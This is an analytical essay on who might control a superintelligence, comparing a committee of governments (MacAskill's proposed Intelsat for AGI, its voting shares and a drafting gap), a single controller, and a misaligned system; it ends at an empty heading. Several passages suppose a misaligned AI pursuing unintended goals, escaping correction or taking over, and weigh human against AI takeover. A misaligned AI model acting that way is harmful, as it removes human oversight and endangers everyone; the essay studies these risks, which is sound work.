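# Who Should Control a Superintelligence: A Committee of Governments, a Single Controller or a Misaligned System

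## The three outcomes compared, and what the comparison assumes

A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but several companies are working towards its expected forerunner, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful work that humans can do. If one project reached superintelligence well before everyone else, the people who controlled it might gain power over the whole world, and the long-run future would then depend on who they were and what they wanted. If nobody controlled the system, the future would depend on the goals it had acquired.

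Writers on AI governance compare three outcomes. In the first, a committee of governments decides what to tell the superintelligence to do. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, sketches such a committee in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found an organisation he calls Intelsat for AGI, and their representatives would vote on decisions such as whether to put a new model into use.

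Under a single controller, the system obeys one person, or a very small group acting as one. The controller could be a chief executive whose company builds a superintelligence first and whose system obeys the chief executive over the board, the shareholders and the state. It could also be a president who takes charge of a national AI project and answers to nobody.

A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals its makers did not intend, and no human can control or correct it. For example, developers might reward a system for finishing engineering projects, and it might end up pursuing construction for its own sake and covering farmland with power stations, without any malice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that the main worry is harm as a by-product, for instance when a system consumes resources that people need.

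### Whose goals the system follows

Both kinds of human control assume that the superintelligence is intent-aligned, meaning that it does what its controller wants, whether or not that is good. A value-aligned system would act on good values of its own and might refuse its controller. For example, it would decline a head of state's order to rig an election, which an intent-aligned system would carry out. If the first superintelligence were value-aligned, who controls it would matter much less, although somebody would still have chosen its values during development.

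Seth Herd argues in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* that value alignment is the better result but that developers will probably try intent alignment first. Developers who want an obedient system need not define good values, and they need not get everything right at the first attempt, because they can order the system to explain its own workings or to shut down while they repair it. Herd adds that the people who run AGI projects prefer their own values to an average of everybody's, so intent alignment will appeal to them if it looks even slightly safer. He acknowledges that it would leave "fallible, selfish humans" in charge of something immensely destructive.

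Others think this order of work is a mistake. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment first could increase the risk of catastrophe, and that developers should aim at values that a society has chosen democratically. The two sides disagree about whether an obedient system can help its makers build a value-aligned one before someone misuses the obedient one. Herd thinks it probably can, but the answer seems to depend heavily on who gives the system orders in the meantime.

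### From the first AGI project to a world government

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that control of one AI project would amount to control of the world. They describe the research note as work in progress.

The comparison assumes that alignment is achievable. The first project to build AGI then has to choose an alignment target, meaning the goals, rules or written constitution that developers try to give a system. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including on how to interpret unclear parts of the constitution and whether to change it. By default, then, the board controls how its AGI and the project's later systems behave.

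The next stage is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI does the research that improves AI. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and unless other actors step in quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar give some speculative examples of what the project could then do: automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a de facto world government, though nobody designed it as one. It would decide what happens next, including whether to hand power back by publishing the model or passing it to elected leaders.

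When the same text appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a reader objected that any AGI, aligned or not, leads to AI takeover. The reader argued that human masters could soon raise their own intelligence to the system's level and would then hardly count as human rulers. If the system had a standing instruction to block anything that might end human rule, it would itself be the ruler. The reader is right about the standing instruction, since an order that no later government can revoke does move power from people to the system. But the identity of the first controller still matters, because that controller decides whether to give the order and who gets to become more than human.

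The argument also requires progress to be fast, to last long enough, and to be concentrated enough that the leading project can keep improving its systems without relying on outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar say that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, but they do not claim to know that these conditions will hold.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad review of that evidence. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its central quantities is *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all AI research, better systems have the effect of a larger research workforce, but new ideas also get harder to find. The value of *r* reflects the balance between these two effects. Progress slows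 if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the review relies on, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the models simplified.

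The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about the extreme cases. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth that approaches infinity at a definite date is harder to get than recent economics-style models suggest, because the time for each trip round the feedback loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. This is a real obstacle, since the largest training runs can currently take three months or more. But Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, and a project would not need infinite growth to leave its rivals far behind.

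It is harder to say how long an explosion could last. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop it, and little direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces runaway growth within six years. Ord's point about the length of each cycle is relevant to any such result.

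Concentration may be the weakest of the conditions. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if an intelligence explosion compressed a year's progress into five weeks, a rival four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, as well as James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. They themselves consider such forecasts close to guesswork, like a gorilla's guesses about how humans might defeat it.

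If the conditions fail and rivals catch up, the result may be what MacAskill and Hadshar summarise as "not much", with effects on the real world arriving slowly and existing governments coping. Nobody would then rule the world through one machine, and the choice between a committee and a single controller would narrow to how one powerful project among several governs itself. The danger of misalignment would not shrink in the same way, because several systems of similar strength could each escape correction. Herd thinks that even a world with several obedient, or "intent-aligned", AGIs, each able to improve itself, looks highly dangerous, though not certain to end in disaster.

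### Which developer is likeliest to get there

MacAskill and Hadshar consider three kinds of developer (a private company, a single government and a consortium of governments) and think the company is the least likely to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once the company's strength becomes clear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might also give the United States a legal way to bring AGI development into one government project. The Act lets the executive compel firms to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of materials.

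All this depends on the government noticing in time. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it. A late intervention might also fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts any existing political or military authority, including the one meant to step in. So the ranking of developers is plausible for a slow or visible rise to power but much less secure for a fast and secret one. Even a successful intervention could still leave a single controller, because the head of state may end up in command.

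A government project has no higher authority at home to check it. Other countries could try to check it by threatening war or withholding parts essential to making chips in order to obtain the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computers run it. A consortium would be harder to check from outside because it would have more hard power, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries. These features would help it win, but they would also remove most of the external restraints on it, so its internal rules would have to restrain it instead.

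### Better once it has happened, and better to aim for

The best of the three outcomes may not be the best one to work towards, because trying to bring about one changes the odds of the others. Someone might think a well-run committee would be the best outcome and still oppose trying to create one, because they think governments would manage the technical work badly and the attempt would probably end with a misaligned system.

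In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, assumes that a takeover has already occurred and asks whether a human or an AI would do worse with the power. The assumption matters because a takeover is itself evidence about whoever carried it out. A person who seized the world is probably less moral than the average person. If an AI did so, its makers failed to keep it correctable, which suggests, though less strongly, that they also failed to give it good values. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover is less bad, in what he calls a rough research note. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people there had considered the matter earlier and reached the opposite view. How hard to work against each danger also depends on how likely each is and how much a given effort would change those odds. The comparison does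 not cover a committee formed by treaty, since its members need not have seized power.

MacAskill argues about what to aim for, comparing an international project with its realistic alternatives. He expects a coalition to carry a lower risk of dictatorship than a project run by the United States alone, and perhaps to hold a larger lead, which would leave time to pause during an intelligence explosion. But a coalition might also be slowed by bureaucracy and fall behind competitors or blunder into AI takeover, and secrets could leak from its larger number of participants. Compared with regulated private companies, a coalition could reduce racing but concentrate power more. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but MacAskill thinks it is less feasible.

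In their joint note, MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes a democratic coalition more desirable, and they leave open whether it is desirable all things considered. In a footnote they concede that pushing for a government-led project might increase the chance of extreme concentration of power, or of AI takeover if governments handle that risk less competently than companies do. They also think the choice of project design affects the risk of autocracy more than the risk of misalignment. Much of their case rests on that judgement, but they give no argument for it.

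Timing also limits which outcomes people can aim for. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that rivals have a reason to agree to share power only while nobody knows who will win. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to most parties than a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to sign. Someone who judges shared control the best outcome might therefore find that it is too late to aim for it.

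### What "better" can mean

The simplest measure is whether humanity survives. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses "Surviving" more broadly, to mean the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. The catastrophes he has in mind include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Freedom from domination is a separate criterion, met only if nobody can impose their will on everybody else without an effective check. A benevolent dictator therefore fails this test. Welfare means how well lives go, so judging it depends on whose lives count. MacAskill and Hadshar include future people, animals and digital minds, most of whom would have no vote under any of these arrangements.

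The last measure is how much of the long-run future's possible value is achieved. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "Flourishing" to mean the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. His illustration assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is 10% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Raising the future's quality to 100%, with survival still at 80%, would add 72% (80% × 90%), 36 times as much.

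These numbers are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. They compare the size of two problems, not how easily anyone could solve them. He thinks the strongest argument against his approach is doubt about whether people can improve the long-run future at all. He also accepts that special obligations to people alive now give extra weight to survival.

The ranking of the three outcomes can depend on the measure. A committee that ended poverty, protected everyone's rights and then made its settlement permanent would score well on survival, freedom and the welfare of people now alive. But MacAskill thinks that even a common-sense utopia may fall far short of the best feasible futures, so the committee might realise only a small part of what the future could hold. A single controller who began as a dictator and later opened the large decisions to wide reflection might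 do better on long-run value, after years in which one person had complete power over everyone else. A misaligned system that killed everybody painlessly would come last on survival, but a sadistic dictator could do worse on welfare.

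## How a committee of governments would vote

A committee of governments needs a rule for choosing one instruction to give the system when its members disagree. Depending on the rule, the members could share control or the largest member could be left in charge. The most detailed design is Intelsat for AGI, which MacAskill sketched for Forethought along with a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them for criticism.

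### Members and shares

The nine founders fall into two groups. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement, so they already trust each other with secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things that chip-making depends on, which gives them leverage over anyone who wants to build AGI. Taiwan is essential to chip-making too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. China and Taiwan could both join later as non-founding members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

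Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares in the project. The United States would buy 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Half of this reserve would be split equally by country and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes.

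A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would hold 15% between them, an average of just under 1.9% each. If they divided it according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1% and have no seat. Countries that held only reserved equity would have invested nothing, so they would have no seat either.

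MacAskill defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, since the most likely alternative to an international project is a project that the United States dominates anyway. He thinks the United States might still accept partners because they would share the cost, bring researchers and secure its supply of chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. He admits these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and that they could lose all their power to whoever builds it.

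### Which decisions need more than American support

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could pass or block any of these decisions on its own. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day, which should also limit bureaucracy.

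The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision. Four concern the technology: which laboratory gets the development contract, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to pass the intellectual property to private companies. Three concern discipline: whether to refuse a willing applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to enforce the organisation's agreements. The last two are amendments to the treaty and constraints on the AI's constitution, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person.

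The list omits several important choices, including the size of a training run, a pause in training and the use of a model inside the project. An intelligence explosion would happen largely inside the project, before anyone deployed the resulting system to the public. Unless "deploy" covers internal use, a simple majority could start the explosion and decide whether to slow it down, and the United States has a simple majority by itself. The members could close some of this gap through the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for building more capable models and also needs a two-thirds vote.

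In the main text of the proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, which is six. The United States can block any major decision because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, however little equity they own, so the four chip-supplying founders could do it together. The five Five Eyes countries would need the agreement of at least one of those four to reach six.

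The test based on votes requires two-thirds in favour of a major decision, and the United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%. If no other country voted in favour, the founders would clear the threshold by only a third of a percentage point, so almost any one of them could defeat the decision by dissenting. With enough votes from other countries, the decision would pass even if several founders dissented.

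### Whose equity counts

These figures assume that the total stays at 100. But shares held by companies and unsold shares carry no votes. If the project excludes them from the total when it counts votes, the American percentage rises.

| Equity that counts towards the total | Total | US share of votes | Other founders' share | US alone reaches two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
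| Everything except the reserve for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
| Everything except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The United States reaches two-thirds by itself whenever the total falls to 78 or below. If the reserved equity carries votes, that happens once companies and individuals hold at least 22 of the 23 points for sale. If it does not, they need to hold only 12. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that the reserved equity would not carry votes. The United States would also start above two-thirds, because nobody would have bought any of the 23 points on the first day.

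Only the requirement for two-thirds of the founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty does not mention that requirement. The treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. It gives votes "in proportion to equity" and denies them to companies, but does not specify whether company shares still count toward the total. The proposal's footnotes do not settle this either. According to one footnote, the distribution under-represents most of humanity but may still be the best feasible one.

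On one natural reading of the draft treaty, the United States could carry every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty, which would in effect put a single government in charge. This looks like a drafting slip, because MacAskill clearly intends "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions. Writing the founders' count into the treaty or fixing the total at 100 would easily correct it.

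### How the original Intelsat shared its votes

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States could have built the satellite network alone but chose to have partners, largely because a shared system serving poor countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

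Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing the founders' shares proportionally, so 60.1% would fall to 49.9%. A minimum of 50.5% implies a starting share of nearly 61%.

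*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the governing committee to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States, as the largest member, therefore had a veto on these matters, but it also needed about a third of everyone else's votes to pass anything on the list.

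If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

A margin over the largest member has an advantage over MacAskill's rule because the largest member can never supply the margin itself, whatever happens to the total. If an AGI treaty required a margin of 5 points, for example, the United States would need the support of other countries holding at least 5 points of equity for every major decision, even if companies bought all the shares for sale.

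American influence fell under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973. Its text in the United Nations treaty series caps any one governor at 40% of the votes and divides the excess equally among the others. A decision of substance could pass with the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a complete veto. Two further bodies, one for the member governments and one for the signatories that had invested, gave each member one vote.

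By 1996 the American signatory, a private corporation called COMSAT, held 19% of the investment in Intelsat, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This was still the largest share. Intelsat tied shares to use, so the American share could fall as other countries used the network more. MacAskill's treaty ties votes to equity and sets the American share at 52%, so growth elsewhere would not dilute it. However, the treaty is interim, and a later agreement could change the figure.

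Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept a dominant partner if they have a real say in the decisions they care about most. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since an outvoted Intelsat member might lose a contract but not its independence. Forethought acknowledges that the military stakes are higher with AGI, but notes that the United States also depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, so they might hold out for better terms than they got in 1964.

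### Vetoes, equal votes and votes by population

Governments have tried many other rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that about 45% of a set of 266 organisations from after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. The overview is a rough note that took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models, so its details need checking before anyone relies on them.

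Requiring more votes to pass a decision makes it harder for the majority to exploit the minority, but it also makes decisions slower. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory and blame the difficulty of designing a good one more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt.

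A United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The great powers insisted on the veto, and the smaller countries insisted on the high threshold so that the five would need their votes too. Forethought describes the result as gridlock by default. MacAskill's design gives a veto only to the United States. If an AGI committee also gave one to China, China would have a much stronger reason to join, but either country could then block any major decision.

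With one vote for each country, any five of the nine founders could overrule the United States, which would have paid for more than half of the project. Great powers have accepted this rule mainly where losing a vote does them little harm. The UN General Assembly uses it, but powerful states made sure that most of its resolutions are not binding. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, refused to adopt weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. An AGI committee with equal votes would probably lose the United States, the member it most needed.

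Weighting votes by population would make the committee more representative, though the effect depends on which governments belong to it. The Council of the European Union takes both states and population into account. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must object to block a law, so the three largest cannot block one alone.

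The United States has about 45% of the combined population of MacAskill's nine founders. Under the EU's formula, it could not pass a decision alone and would need three allies to block one. If China and India joined and votes were allocated by population alone, the American share would drop to about 9%, while China and India would together have nearly 80%. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to that.

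States also tend to reserve their strictest voting rules for money and security. NATO decides unanimously, the EU requires unanimity on tax and security, and the International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes to change its members' quotas, which gives the United States a veto. Controlling a superintelligence is more like NATO's work than like running a telephone network, so governments that understood what they were signing might insist on unanimity for major decisions, despite the Intelsat precedent.

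ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, offers a possible compromise. The EU holds about 45% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States hold about 9% each. Decisions on the budget, new members and amendments must be unanimous. So China, Russia and the United States have accepted a lopsided distribution of votes in a technology project, as long as each could veto the most important decisions.

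### Whether several governments would decide better than one

The classic argument for group decisions is the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It applies when a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and voters make mistakes independently. A majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

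Suppose each of nine governments has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe to deploy. A majority of the nine would be right about 73% of the time. But if each had only a 40% chance, the majority would be right about 27% of the time, less often than any one government.

Intelsat for AGI would gain nothing from this effect in ordinary decisions, because the American vote decides them. The committee would be right exactly as often as the United States is, unless the other members persuade the United States to vote differently.

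A major decision, by contrast, needs the consent of the United States and five of the other eight founders if the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. If each government has the same 60% accuracy, the committee would approve a safe model about 36% of the time and an unsafe one about 7% of the time. The United States alone would approve 60% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. The rule therefore prevents most bad approvals but also blocks many good ones. That tradeoff is good for an irreversible decision, such as publishing model weights, but poor when delay is itself dangerous.

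The theorem's independence condition is the least likely to hold here. If nine governments all relied on the developer's safety tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their nine votes would carry little more information than one. Using separate evaluation teams would help more than adding members. The theorem also does not apply when members want different things, for example when they vote on how to divide the profits.

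In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan compared individual and group decisions in a laboratory experiment. Princeton students ran a simulated central bank, both alone and in groups of five, with targets of 5% for unemployment and 2% for inflation. A shock hit the economy at an unknown moment, and the students had to detect it through the noise in the data and change the interest rate. The groups scored higher on average and, to the researchers' surprise, did not react more slowly. Groups that had to be unanimous were about as quick as groups that decided by majority.

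The result on quality is encouraging for committees, but the result on speed applies less well to governments. Blinder and Morgan measured delay as the number of periods of simulated data that passed before a change, so an hour of argument between two periods would not have counted. The students also shared a single goal and had no governments at home to consult, advantages that diplomats lack.

Evidence from real organisations is less favourable to strict voting rules. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations. Delegates rated their organisation lower at solving problems if it decided by consensus, and higher if it had an independent secretariat and a practice of real deliberation. These ratings are impressions, and organisations with harder problems may be more likely to choose consensus. Still, the finding suggests that a committee's staff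 and working habits may matter as much as its voting threshold.

The Security Council's record shows that a veto's effect depends heavily on relations between the countries that hold it. The Council adopted 646 resolutions from 1946 to the end of 1989, about 15 a year. In the next ten years it adopted 638, about 64 a year, with the same five vetoes. Demand for peacekeeping also grew in that decade, and the number of resolutions does not measure their quality. Still, the end of the Cold War changed the Council's output far more than any plausible reform of its voting rule would have. A committee of allies might rarely be deadlocked at first but become unable to act if the allies fell out.

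During an intelligence explosion, a lot of progress could happen in a delay that diplomats consider short. If a year of progress at today's pace took five weeks, Intelsat's 60-day waiting period would cover about 20 months of progress. The committee would need to decide in advance what happens while its members have not reached agreement.

Under MacAskill's rule, a model stays undeployed unless it wins two-thirds of the vote, which is a cautious default. But a member that broke the rules could also carry on until two-thirds agreed to stop it. Constraints on the AI's constitution are the most worrying case. If the members had to adopt them by vote after the project began, the United States could veto a ban on loyalty to any single country. If the ban were in the original treaty, removing it would require a supermajority. This would protect the ban only if the treaty also included the founders'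 count or fixed the total at 100, because otherwise the United States might reach two-thirds by itself.

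## What a committee would tell a superintelligence to do

Whatever its voting rule, a committee has to turn its members' different aims into something a superintelligence can follow. It could vote on orders one at a time, write a constitution that the system must obey even against the committee's later wishes, or build a value-aligned system and let it decide.

### Separate orders or a constitution

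If the committee gives separate orders, the system's only lasting aim is to do what the members have voted for. Governments that disagree about what makes a good life could still agree to order the system to develop a malaria vaccine, and could cancel an order that turned out badly. Nobody would have to define good values in advance, which is the advantage Herd sees in intent alignment generally.

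A system that ran much of the economy would make millions of choices between two committee meetings, and the members would never vote on most of them. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems with a lot of discretion, as he told Rob Wiblin in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). The system's default behaviour might then matter more than the committee's orders. Voting on each order separately also gives the minority no protection, since a majority that orders a vaccine one month could order surveillance of the minority's voters the next.

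A constitution would cover the choices nobody votes on, and it could bind the committee too. MacAskill describes a range of possible systems, from an AI that its user can turn to any purpose, like a hammer, to one with goals entirely its own. He favours something in between, with broad and uncontroversial prosocial drives but no particular moral view to promote. Such a system might carry out most of the committee's decisions but refuse to help one member blackmail another.

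MacAskill also thinks that several countries writing a constitution together are less likely to produce an AI loyal to one head of state. This seems right, because each country has reason to check the draft for clauses that favour the others. But a ban on loyalty to one leader does not specify the system's goals.

The constitution binds the committee only if the members cannot easily amend it or retrain the system. But if amendment is very hard, early mistakes become permanent. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought makes the whole arrangement interim and requires the members to agree on a definitive one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If progress were ten times faster than today, those five years would bring fifty years' worth, so the interim constitution would also have to forbid irreversible steps such as claiming distant star systems.

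### Why present agreement may not last

Governments agree that health, wealth and personal freedom are good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people agree on these goods because they are useful for almost any purpose, and that this agreement will probably weaken as technology improves. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases. Given a superintelligence, the first might want to create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second might consider nearly worthless. A committee that easily agreed on a constitution could therefore have much more trouble applying it later.

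Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual errors that cause some moral disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse still doubt that most people would converge on the same values. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it do not want to act on it. If there is none, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to end up agreeing. Governments might also choose AI advisers that share their assumptions, as politicians now do with human advisers.

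### The argument from moral diversity

MacAskill and Hadshar see some disagreement as an advantage. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, they argue that a good future needs diverse moral views and the ability to compromise between them. Diversity makes it likely that at least some of the parties are thoughtful and morally reflective.

They measure the gain in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler is a gain of eight orders of magnitude. Expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have roughly 760 million people, so including everyone else would multiply the number represented by about eleven. By this measure, replacing an autocrat with a coalition of democracies matters far more than extending the coalition to the whole world.

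The count is based on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of the number of people represented, so that going from one person to ten is worth as much as going from ten million to a hundred million. MacAskill and Hadshar do not defend this assumption. Another measure of diversity is the chance that a group includes at least one person with a moral view that a good future needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that at least about one person in a million must hold the correct view for trade to work. If a view is that rare and the group is a random sample of humanity, a group of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it, a group of 100,000 about 10%, a million 63%, and ten million more than 99.99%. Nearly all the gain comes between the hundred-thousandth person and the ten-millionth. For a view that one person in ten holds, 44 people give a 99% chance.

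So the logarithm is a poor general rule, but the claim that the last step adds little still holds and even looks stronger. However, that claim depends heavily on the sample being random, and Muslims and Hindus, who make up about 40% of humanity, are small minorities in all nine founding countries. Being present also doesn't guarantee influence, since a view with a hundred supporters among a hundred million people will lose every vote unless its supporters can bargain.

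The argument has a bigger problem with representation, because nine delegates would do the voting. Going from one ruler to nine delegates increases the number of people who decide by slightly less than one order of magnitude, and not at all on ordinary matters, which the American vote settles. An elected American president acting alone already represents about 340 million people, which is more than eight orders of magnitude above a ruler who represents only himself. The argument's figure of eight orders of magnitude therefore compares the committee with that kind of ruler, and does not show that a committee is better than one elected leader who remains accountable.

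Delegates also leave out much of the diversity of opinion within their countries. A view held by a tenth of voters in every member country may have no delegate at all. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, pointed out that people often agree more with some foreigners than with many of their compatriots. The main political disagreements would then be within countries rather than between them, and nine governments could easily share the same blind spots. Including opposition parties in the delegations would preserve more diversity than adding countries chosen for their similarity.

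A more modest argument for the committee still holds. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection, and that people tend to reflect better when they deal with others. Delegates who need each other's votes have to give reasons, though the American delegate would need other votes only for major decisions.

### Dividing resources between different aims

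Bargaining can give a small minority most of what it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a comfortable, recognisably human utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians, which would give each side a future close to the best it could imagine.

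Suppose two members, North and South, have 100 units of resources to divide. North wants security and prosperity for its own people, which 10 units would fully provide. If South wants to preserve Earth's wildlife, and that also takes only 10 units, both can have everything they want with 80 units left over. If South instead wants as many happy minds as possible and values every unit equally, North can take its 10 units and South still gets 90% of its ideal.

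Now suppose North also wants everything, so that it can fill space with monuments. Every unit that goes to one member is lost to the other, so no division is better for both than an even split. Only a use of resources that serves both aims, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "hybrid good", could make both better off. The bottom row of the table assumes that such a use exists and gives each member 80% as much value per unit as its own favourite use.

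| What the members want | Division | North achieves | South achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs only 10 units | 50 each | 100% | 100% |
| North needs 10, South wants everything | 10 and 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Both want everything, no shared use | 50 each | 50% | 50% |
| Both want everything, good shared use | All 100 shared | 80% | 80% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the sides are unlikely to find a good shared use of resources when each has a very specific idea of the best use. Similar values may even make a bargain harder to reach. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Wealth could make the problem worse, because once members have satisfied the wants that take few resources, they will turn to those that have no limit.

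Rivals also have a reason to share power while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much, and both would prefer it to the gamble unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92%.

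The result depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If each country valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, and both would very slightly prefer it to the deal. So governments with limited aims have a strong reason to settle the division in the founding treaty, while those with unlimited aims have almost none. Members might also regret signing early, because they might give away resources before they understand what they could do with them. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit and setting expiry dates for deals between great powers.

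### When threats destroy the gain

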